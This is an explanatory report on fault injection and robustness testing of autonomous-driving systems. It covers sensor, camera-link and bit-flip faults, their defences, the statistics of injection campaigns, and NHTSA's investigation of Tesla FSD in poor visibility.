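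Longer-lasting faults can be dangerous even when they aren't chosen by a guided search. Setting the throttle to its maximum for 30 consecutive frames led to an unsafe state in Apollo when the fault came too late for the car to slow down again. Jha and colleagues also found that DriveAV coped better than Apollo when obstacles vanished from its list or were misclassified. They attribute this partly to a separate network in DriveAV that detects free road regardless of what the obstacles are. Such a network might have helped in Tempe, where the planner's reaction depended on the object's label.

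### FADE's sensor faults

DriveFI overwrites values inside the software, so its results do not show which sensor problems could produce those values. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) model the sensor problems themselves. Their tool, FADE, has 16 fault models for cameras and 8 for LiDAR. Some represent damage, such as a cracked lens, and others represent outside influences, such as rain or strong light.

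Each model is a formula with adjustable parameters. For raindrops on the lens, FADE draws slanted streaks across the image. Under a streak, a pixel's brightness becomes

*t* × clean brightness + (1 − *t*) × noise,

where *t* is the transparency of the water. If the clean brightness is 100, *t* is 0.7 and the noise value is 20, the result is 76. The number, length and angle of the streaks can also vary. For a LiDAR that a bump has tilted, FADE rotates the whole point cloud.

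FADE uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful parameter settings. It starts with random settings, keeps the best four, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. A setting scores highly if it shortens the estimated time to a collision or moves the car far from the path it took without the fault. The search ends when the best four stay the same for three generations.

Tian and colleagues compared this search with random settings more fairly than the DriveFI team did, using the same scenarios and the same number of settings for both. The guided search found more violations, but testing random settings still revealed every type of LiDAR fault that could cause one. Guidance therefore mattered less for discovering which types of LiDAR fault are dangerous than for finding many examples of each.

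### Whether the fault caused the violation

A simulated car can crash for reasons unrelated to the injected fault. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier studies of camera faults for not ruling this out. FADE first runs each scenario without a fault, and repeats it with the fault only if the car committed no violation. The car commits a violation if it collides, obstructs another road user, speeds, runs a red light or fails to reach a destination that it reached without the fault. The fault counts as dangerous in that scenario only if more than five of its settings lead to violations.

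This pairing excludes scenarios in which the car always fails, but it works less well for those in which the car fails occasionally, for instance because of small timing differences between software modules. Suppose a car fails in 10% of its runs through a scenario without any fault. The single clean run will pass nine times out of ten. If FADE then tested 50 settings of a harmless fault, there would be a 38% chance of more than five violations, which is enough for the fault to be wrongly counted as dangerous.

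Repeating the clean run reduces this risk. Twenty clean runs would expose such a scenario 88% of the time. DriveFI ran each of its scenarios 50 times without injecting faults and saw no hazards, which makes a true hazard rate above 6% unlikely. Tian and colleagues instead repeated their whole experiment ten times and got consistent results. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between faults, though it could explain some of the very small counts.

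### Apollo's response to 24 sensor faults

Tian and colleagues tested only Apollo. The table gives the average number of violations per repetition, and each repetition used 100 scenarios per fault.

| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Tilted sensor | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Displaced sensor | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
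| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Crosstalk from other LiDARs | 78.6 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Missing laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 | | |
| Ice | 2.7 | | |
| Dust | 1.8 | | |
| Five others, including mist | 0.2–0.6 each | | |

Even the least harmful LiDAR fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. Apollo takes its distances from the LiDAR, so tilting the LiDAR makes objects appear in the wrong places, and the camera cannot correct their positions. A tilted camera caused only 0.6 violations on average. The camera matters more for traffic lights. When the camera's white balance shifted towards red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the junction. A shift towards yellow made it treat yellow lights as green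 and drive through.

FADE searches for the most harmful version of each fault, so its figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The figures also depend on the formula used to simulate each fault. Tian and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same scenarios and search but used the corruption formulas of an existing benchmark. Misalignment between the sensors caused 52.5 violations instead of 95.9, and image noise caused 18.6 instead of 33.3.

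To check the simulated results, the team used a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They stuck paper over part of the camera lens, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the LiDAR, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. For each of these five faults, they tried to reproduce ten simulated violations, and they did this five times with a new selection each time. On average, the vehicle also failed in 60% of the cases with the partly covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with the tilted LiDAR, 80% with the moved LiDAR and 92% with the torch.

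These rates are good evidence that many of the simulated failures can happen to a real car. Tian and colleagues concede that they left out faults that would have damaged the sensors and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They also chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation. Because every physical test started from a simulated violation, the experiment does not show how often a fault that seemed harmless in the simulator would cause trouble on the road.

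### Whether component scores predict driving failures

Whole-system tests take a lot of time and computing, so a component score would be a useful substitute if it gave the same information. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) measured both kinds of result for many of the same image changes. The component test used SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. It was scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a fraction of the total area they cover, as in the rule for matching detection boxes. The driving test used DAVE-2, a network that steers and controls speed from camera images, on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

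The table gives selected results, averaged over five strengths. Success means the car reached the end of the road in time without leaving its lane.

| Change to the image | SegFormer IoU | Success in Udacity (%) | Success in Donkey Car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96 | 100 |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24 | 82 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54 | 90 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30 | 96 |
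| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68 | 46 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90 | 52 |

Impulse noise made segmentation much worse but hardly affected driving. Snow barely changed the segmentation score, yet the car failed on 70% of its drives in Udacity. Across the 31 image changes with a score in each column, the correlation between IoU and driving success is only 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none.

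These correlations show that an engineer cannot rank corruptions by their effect on one network and assume that the ranking holds for another. They do not prove that perception scores are useless, because SegFormer did not supply DAVE-2 with information, and the two networks had different tasks and training images. In a second experiment, both networks' scores in simulated fog rose after extra training on altered images, SegFormer's IoU from 0.37 to 0.52 and DAVE-2's success rate from 14% to 57%. However, DAVE-2's steering became less smooth in most other conditions, which the success rate does not capture.

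*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) contains a more direct test, in which the perception errors do reach the planner. The researchers looked for errors that left the perception score as high as possible but still made the car break a driving rule, for example by colliding. Their search has three stages:

1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive. If the car then crashes, that vehicle matters.
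2. Shorten the period for which the vehicle is hidden until the crash only just happens.
3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and heading. Keep each change that raises the perception score and still leads to a crash.

They found such errors for two different planners in urban and motorway scenarios in CARLA. A detector can score well even when its errors lead to a crash. Suppose it misses a vehicle in 20 of 200 frames, recorded at ten frames per second. Its recall is 90% however the misses are distributed. The tracking software that Sadeghi and colleagues used keeps tracking an object for one second after its last detection, so it can bridge isolated misses. If all 20 occur in a row, the vehicle is missing from the planner's input for about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

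For this reason, they also used a version of the nuScenes detection score with a penalty for the longest unbroken gap in an object's track. Testers could report that gap alongside average precision with little extra work. Few errors similar to the harmful ones that the search found also caused a failure, so a random perception error would probably seldom match a harmful one, and an average over random errors could miss them.

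### Sending false perceptions to the planner

The planner's input is also a practical place to inject faults, because the tester does not need to model a sensor or a neural network. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that changes what the planner receives about other vehicles. Hallucinations here are false perceptions that the planner treats as real. The team simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached from the left. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

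The table gives the odds ratio for each kind of error, which is the odds of a collision with the error switched on divided by the odds without it.

| Error | Effect on the planner's information | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is absent | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All vehicles in a sector are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear in the wrong direction | 2.52 |
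| Phantom | A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay | Information is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Vehicles appear too near or too far | 1.46 |

If the car collides in 1% of normal runs, the odds of a collision are 1 to 99. An odds ratio of 5.2 raises those odds to 5.2 to 99, or a collision in about 5% of runs. The result for linear drift was not statistically significant, partly because that error had the fewest runs.

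The ratios understate the danger of an error that does occur. In half of the runs with injection switched on, the error either lasted the whole run or never occurred, and its probability of occurring was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, about four in five of those runs contained no false perception, but they still count towards the ratios.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the average minimum distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. This fall is harder to attribute to the injected errors, because the error probability explained almost none of the remaining variation in distance. If the errors had caused the fall, it should have been much larger at a probability of 50% than at 1%. Something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. The probability did matter for collisions, which makes the odds ratios more convincing.

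Which errors are more dangerous probably depends on the junction. A car that must give way is in danger when it fails to detect traffic, whereas a phantom vehicle may only make it wait. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a phantom vehicle could be much more dangerous.

### Simulator realism

The results from Udacity and Donkey Car show how much the choice of simulator can matter. With false colours, DAVE-2 succeeded on 24% of drives in one and 82% in the other. Across the 31 image changes, success in the two simulators had a correlation of only 0.30. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the cars' physics explains much of the difference. Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly as commanded. The team also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so the two networks may respond differently to the same image.

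The team responds to the objection that two simulators are too few by saying that dozens exist and none has become a comprehensive standard. They argue that the size and frequency of failures change between simulators but that their main findings do not. This is reasonable for the finding that ordinary image changes can make a driving system fail, which held in both simulators. It does not apply to which changes are worst, since those differed between the two. The team recommends checking results in more than one simulator and accepts that gains in simulation may not carry over to real roads.

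The injection software can also distort a test. Altering each image takes time, and the delay from a slow alteration could be enough to make the car crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore required every alteration to take less than 33.3 milliseconds, the time between two frames in the faster simulator, and excluded zoom blur, which took 95.6 milliseconds.

DriveFI's model of the car leaves out skidding, hills and road conditions. Jha and colleagues say that including these would require more assumptions about tyres, weather and terrain, and that others can extend the method. The omission limits which faults count as critical. In the motorway example, a car that could brake at only 2 m/s² on ice would need 281 metres to stop instead of 112, so its margin would be negative before any fault occurred.

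Nascimento and colleagues take their perception data from the simulator's record of where everything is and add some sensor error. They do not claim that their sensors are realistic, because they aim to isolate how a false perception affects the car's decisions. This is a sound way to study a planner, but it does not show how often a real perception system would make each mistake. To narrow this gap, Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the misses and position errors that the detector BEVFusion makes on real data from nuScenes. They used this network to tune their driving system to cope with typical errors before they searched for unusual ones.

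A physical check is most informative if it includes simulated safe drives as well as simulated violations. Suppose an engineer reproduces 50 of each on a test track, and the real car fails in 40 of the simulated violations and 15 of the simulated safe drives. The failure rate would be 80% for the drives the simulator classed as violations, but also 30% for those it classed as safe. FADE's physical experiment estimates only how often simulated violations lead to real failures.

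## Bit flips and broken camera links: injecting hardware faults

DriveFI and FADE alter data inside software in simulation, so neither tests the cable and receiving circuits between a camera and the car's computer. *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (Rai, 2026) describes a device that General Motors built to test those parts. Rai manages engineers at the company, so this is GM's own account, not an independent evaluation. The device is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. It takes the camera's place, generates a test video and breaks it on command.

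### Faults on the camera link

The camera link follows MIPI CSI-2, a standard that splits each frame into packets. Long packets usually carry one line of pixels each, and short packets mark events such as the end of a frame. The sender adds a checksum to each line, calculated from its data. The receiver recalculates the checksum, and a mismatch means the line changed in transit. An error-correcting code protects the packet headers. The FPGA can inject faults into this link.

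| Group | Faults |
|---|---|
| Failed checks | Wrong line checksum, wrong error-correcting code in a header |
| Missing data | Dropped or shortened lines, no end-of-line or end-of-frame marker |
| Wrong content | Frozen frames, altered pixels, damaged lines of embedded data |
| Electrical (with an add-on board) | Open circuit, short circuit, noise |

Most real cameras cannot produce such faults on request, so engineers previously had to wait for them to occur in a vehicle or provoke them by handling the cables. For example, a worn connector that cuts off one frame in 100,000 would do so about once an hour at 30 frames per second, and the fault may stop when someone touches the cable. With the FPGA, the car's central computer sends a command as part of a test script, and the fault appears at the same frame in every run. If the fault crashes the camera software, a programmer can correct the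 software and repeat the test.

After injecting a fault, the engineers check whether the car's diagnostic functions respond and how the receiving chip and camera software behave. A sensible requirement for a shortened frame would be that the software reports the error, discards the frame and continues with the next good one. Rai writes that the device speeds up debugging and improves quality, but gives no figures for faults detected or defects found. The device sends test patterns instead of road scenes, so it cannot show whether a detector would miss a pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit cuts off frames in recorded drives, which tests the detector but not the link.

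A frozen frame is hard to detect because every repeated line has a correct checksum. The receiver has to check something else, such as whether the frame counter has stopped. Control, a trade publication, reports a Ford recall of 1,075,299 vehicles in which a software error could delay, freeze or blank the reversing camera's image without any warning. A frozen image would look the same to the driver whether a software error or a broken link caused it.

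### Driving with missing frames

The effect of losing camera frames depends on what the car is doing. *FaultGene* reports how often a simulated car completed its task when the driving computer lost a share of these frames. The measurements cover a modular system, which has separate perception, planning and control programs, and an end-to-end system, which is a single network that steers from the front camera.

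| Mission success (%) at a frame loss of | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, sharp bend | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| End-to-end, lane following | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 90.3 |
| End-to-end, sharp bend | 98.4 | 98.4 | 92.6 | 84.6 |

The cameras ran at ten frames per second, so a 10% loss removed about one frame per second. The modular system still followed another vehicle well but failed in almost half of its overtaking manoeuvres, probably because the positions of nearby cars change faster during overtaking. Engineers should therefore test any limit on lost frames in the most demanding manoeuvre the car may perform.

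### What one flipped bit does to a number

Faults can also arise inside the computer that runs the network. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can turn a 0 in memory into a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because it changes data without damaging the chip.

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary numbers,

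value = ± (1 + *f*) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷,

where *e* is the whole number in the exponent bits and *f* is the fraction, between 0 and 1. For 0.5, *f* is 0 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises *e* to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The last fraction bit is worth 2⁻²³, so flipping it adds only 0.5 × 2⁻²³, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

| Original value | Flipped bit | New value |
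|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 2.0 | Top exponent bit | 0 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point number can do very different damage depending on the original value. The flip turns 0.5, where that bit is 0, into an enormous number, and it turns 2.0, where that bit is 1, into zero.

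Many neural networks in cars use 8-bit integers, which take less memory and energy than floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and the software multiplies it by a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is stored as the integer 64, or 01000000. The top bit is worth −128, so flipping it gives −64, a weight of −0.5. Flipping the last bit gives 65, a weight of about 0.508. No single flip can change this weight by more than 1, whereas a flip in the same weight stored as a floating-point number can multiply it by more than 10³⁸.

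### Why most flips disappear

A network discards much of what it calculates. Many layers replace negative values with zero, so an error that makes a negative value more negative has no effect. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in a small group. If the group is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, changing 0.5 to 0.75 makes no difference, but changing it to 1.7 × 10³⁸ sends the wrong value to the next layer. An error that reaches the output changes a classifier's answer only if it changes which class has the highest score.

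Engineers call an error silent data corruption when it changes the output without raising an alarm. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) showed a truck that a network classified as a bird after a soft error. They simulated chips designed for neural networks and injected 3,000 random bit flips into each component, one per run. Pooling and the removal of negative values stopped 84% of the errors in AlexNet before they reached the last layer.

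The number format made a large difference. In AlexNet, bit flips in the calculating circuits changed the top answer in 0.38% of cases with 32-bit floating point. The rate was 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that could represent numbers up to about two million, but roughly 0.03% with another 32-bit format limited to numbers up to about 32. A format with a much wider range than the network needs allows larger errors.

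Flips in memory can do more harm because the chip may read the same wrong value many times. About 3% to 4% of flips in the weight buffers changed the answers of three of the networks, including AlexNet, compared with 66% for the fourth, ConvNet. ConvNet had only three convolutional layers and lacked the normalisation layers that dampen large errors in AlexNet. All four networks are now outdated, and the ConvNet result is a reason to measure a new network's tolerance instead of assuming it.

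### Injecting flips with PyTorchFI

PyTorchFI is an open-source tool for researchers who build networks in the programming framework PyTorch. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI*, explain how it works:

1. The tool runs the network once to record its layers and their sizes.
2. The user chooses a fault, such as a bit flip, a random value or a zero, and the place where it should occur.
3. To corrupt a weight, the tool edits the stored number before the network runs.
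4. To corrupt an intermediate result, it attaches a small function called a hook to the layer. PyTorch calls this function when the layer finishes, and the function changes the chosen value before the next layer receives it.
5. The user compares the answer with that of a fault-free run.

Flipping a bit in an intermediate result simulates a fault that affects one frame, while flipping a bit in a weight simulates a fault that affects every frame until the computer reloads the network.

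Mahmoud and colleagues injected more than 107 million bit flips into six image classifiers that used 8-bit integers. They used only images that each network classified correctly without a fault, so its ordinary mistakes would not count. A little under 1% of the flips changed the top prediction. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes an extension that records where each fault occurred and the value before and after it, which lets an engineer look for patterns among the harmful flips.

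PyTorchFI is fast because the network still runs on an ordinary processor. But the tool can change only numbers that the program can access. A fault in a chip's internal registers may corrupt many of these numbers at once, and the user has to know the pattern of corruption to reproduce it.

### Transformers and driving networks

More recent networks also tolerate most random flips in intermediate results. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) lists results from several studies. In two driving networks, 0.12% and 0.09% of errors affected the output. The studies used different faults and number formats, so small differences between networks mean little.

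In *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025) flipped random bits in the weights of three families of vision transformers. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply as the share of flipped bits rose, mainly because of flips in the exponent. They never flipped the top exponent bit, to avoid infinite or NaN results, so the experiment probably understates the damage.

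Larger models were more vulnerable, which Baradaran and colleagues attribute to errors spreading through the network. But a larger model also has more bits to flip. The largest Swin model has 88 million weights, so an error rate of one bit in 100,000 means about 28,000 flips.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop test of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. Each fault flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot's network while the system was driving. Randomly placed flips caused no collisions, but flips chosen by a guided search and timed for dangerous moments caused forward collisions in 24.5% of runs and side collisions in 61%.

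The comparison exaggerates the advantage of the search, because the random flips affected only sign bits, whereas the search could also flip exponent bits. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.01 changes it by 0.02, but flipping its top exponent bit makes it larger than 10³⁶. The experiment still shows that two wrong bits among millions of weights can make a car crash.

### Faults that flip more than one bit

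Single bit flips model many soft errors reasonably well, but not every hardware fault. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor, such as a connection stuck at 0. They simulated individual logic gates, which took more than three million hours of simulator time, and examined about 600 million corrupted values.

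About half of the corrupted values had become zero, usually because a defect in the control circuits prevented a calculation. Another 48% were wrong but valid numbers, and fewer than 40% of those differed from the correct value in only one bit. Only 1% were infinite or not a number. The corrupted values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, because a graphics processor handles data in groups. Flipping single bits at random would reproduce few of these patterns.

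The team, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, used small test programs instead of complete neural networks, so the results describe the errors that enter a network but not how often those errors change its output. A car's processor may also behave differently from a data-centre processor.

### Defences and what they cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual type corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. For a 64-bit block it typically needs eight check bits, or 12.5% more memory. Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits at a time because such memory cannot correct them. It can still detect them, so a computer could then reload the weights to avoid driving with a corrupted network. But error-correcting memory does not check calculations. Tung and colleagues found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption in a processor that had such memory, due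 to defects outside the memory.

Duplicated computation detects errors in the calculating circuits too. Two units do the same work, and a difference between their results reveals an error. With three units, a majority vote can also correct it. Many of the alarms from duplication are unnecessary, because most errors would have disappeared on their own.

Range limits add less overhead. Engineers run the network without faults, record the smallest and largest values in each layer, and add a margin, which was 10% in the detector Li and colleagues designed in 2017. A value outside the limits triggers an alarm. Ranger, a later method, restricts the value and lets the network continue. If a layer normally produces values up to 50, a limit of 55 would catch 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not a change from 3 to 40. It would also miss a value that has become zero, as about half of Tung and colleagues' corrupted values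 did.

Baradaran and colleagues use parity to detect bit flips in the weights of transformers. They set the last bit of each weight so that the count of ones is even, which barely changes the weight. Any single flip makes the count odd, and the software replaces the weight with zero. Replacing it with zero works because most weights in these transformers are already close to zero. Two flips in the same weight leave the count even, so parity misses them.

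| Defence | Measured or estimated effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range alarm (Li and colleagues) | Detected 92.5% of harmful flips | Software checks alongside the network |
| Ranger | 3 to 50 times better resilience in eight networks | Negligible extra running time |
| Parity and zeroing (Baradaran and colleagues) | Kept transformers reliable up to about one flipped bit in 100,000 | No extra memory |
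| Hardened storage circuits (Li and colleagues) | 100 times fewer failures from these circuits | About 20–25% more area for them |
| Duplicated computation | Detects differences between the copies | About twice the computing |
| Triplicated computation | Can correct an error in one copy | About three times the computing |

Li and colleagues calculated the range alarm's published precision of 90% as 100% minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but still raised an alarm. Precision usually means the share of alarms that are correct. If 10 of 1,000 flips are harmful, the range alarm would catch about nine of them and also flag about 98 harmless ones, so its precision in the usual sense would be only about 8%. That may still be acceptable, since flips are rare and the computer can process the frame again.

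Another defence uses checksums for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network. If *C* = *AB*, adding up the rows of *A* and multiplying the result by *B* gives the sum of the rows of *C*. For example, if that sum should be (62, 72) but the computed rows add up to (62, 80), the second column contains an error. This check would miss two errors that cancel each other in the sum.

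*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests two checksum methods on a real graphics processor with 8-bit arithmetic. Both detected all 20 single-bit faults and all 20 bursts of several flipped bits, but one method missed all ten cases in which the errors were confined to one row of the result. A method that detects every error of one pattern may therefore miss errors of another.

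### How many injections are enough

A tester who sees no failures has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If each random injection causes a failure with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Random injections without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
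|---|---|
| 20 | 15% (14% without the approximation) |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

With only 20 single-bit faults, the checksum test is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. For some buffers, Li and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.00% after 3,000 injections, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.1%. Another buffer's rate of 0.03% represents a single failure in 3,000, which is not enough to show that it is worse than the buffers with none.

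Zhao and colleagues' random bit flips caused no collisions in 400 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the collision rate. This bound holds only if each run used newly drawn bits, because repeating the same harmless flip 400 times would test only one fault. It also applies only to pairs of sign bits in the scenarios they tested.

Once failures occur, a tester can estimate their rate. If the true rate is about 1%, measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 injections.

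These rates are the chance of a wrong answer after a flip. To get the rate per hour of driving, Li and colleagues multiply by the expected number of flips per hour. The main buffer of their simulated chip holds about 6.3 million bits, and they assume 20.49 flips per million bits in a billion hours, or about 129 flips in the whole buffer. If 0.16% of those flips change the answer, as in AlexNet, the buffer causes about 0.2 wrong answers per billion hours. ISO 26262 sets its hardware targets in the same unit, failures per billion hours.

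Testers can save injections by concentrating on the values for which the outcome is hardest to predict. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, divide the values in each layer into groups in which flipping a given bit has a similar effect. The number of injections in each group is proportional to

*W* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)),

where *W* is the share of values in the group and *r* is a risk score from 0 to 1. The score depends on how much the flip changes the number.

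Suppose 90% of values have a risk of 0.001 and 10% have a risk of 0.5. The formula gives 0.028 for the large group and 0.05 for the small one, so the small group receives 64% of the injections. The tester then weights each group's measured failure rate by its share of the values, so the extra injections do not distort the overall estimate. If the scores match the true failure rates, this method needs about an eighth as many injections as uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

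Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI on convolutional networks and on DeiT transformers. It needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier statistical method, and on average 45 times fewer for intermediate results and 11 times fewer for weights. For one small network, they also found the true rates by injecting every possible single bit flip in the intermediate results for 5,000 images. TreeFI's estimates were closer to these rates than the earlier method's.

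As they point out, the method makes sampling more efficient but does not make the faults more realistic. Its error margin applies only to single-bit flips, so even a precise result gives no bound for a permanent defect that sets whole blocks of values to zero.

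## Tesla's degradation detection and how a vehicle should respond to poor vision

A camera can work as designed and still deliver an image too poor to drive by, for instance when a low sun shines into the lens. This causes no checksum failure or defect report, so the car has to detect the problem from the image itself. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises, uses a function called degradation detection to do this. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that function works. It opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

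Tesla's cars once used radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone, and it developed the degradation detector as part of that change.

### What NHTSA has found and what it alleges

Four crashes prompted the investigation. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, in one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3 cars. By March 2026 the list had grown to nine crashes, still with one death.

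NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

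Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update, if installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. By implication, it would have made no difference in the other six. In a second summary with the same title, which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detector. At that point, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

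On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla made the broader claim that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail in very bright areas, because raw data usually has more brightness steps. It could not recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum, or restore contrast that fog or dust removed before the light reached the lens.

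The statements in the case therefore differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Statement | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn appropriately | NHTSA | Alleged defect, under investigation |
| Detection or timely alerts were missing in the reviewed crashes | NHTSA | Preliminary finding |
| The update may have affected three of nine crashes | Tesla | Company's own analysis |
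| Photon counting eliminates degradation from glare | Tesla | Public claim; NHTSA has requested the tests |
| More crashes may have occurred than Tesla reported | NHTSA | Inference from gaps in Tesla's data |

Nine crashes among the 3.2 million vehicles in scope do not give a crash rate, because a rate requires the distance those vehicles drove in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in poor visibility, so even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate that rate. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents.

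### The July 2026 request and the state of the case

An upgrade to an engineering analysis means NHTSA has enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. The agency has not necessarily decided on a recall at that stage.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency put 24 questions to Tesla. Several ask for quantities that an engineer would measure in a robustness test:

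- the time from the moment an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages;
- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed degradations for two versions of the detector;
- any changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and their side effects.

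In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. The agency also asks whether 15 public statements match what the system can do, including Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post saying it can drive in a whiteout.

The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted in response to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) treats the request as aimed at Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. But the document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune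 de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly cautions that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the radar document and needless braking. The answers on detection times, the changed alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August. Outsiders may learn little from the answers, because nearly all of the 55 documents Land Line found on the case page were redacted or were requests for redaction. A Digital Trends timeline (2026) of events up to mid-October lists no decision in the visibility case after the March upgrade.

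In November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to some customers. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather but gives no figure.

### How fast a car may drive when it sees 60 metres

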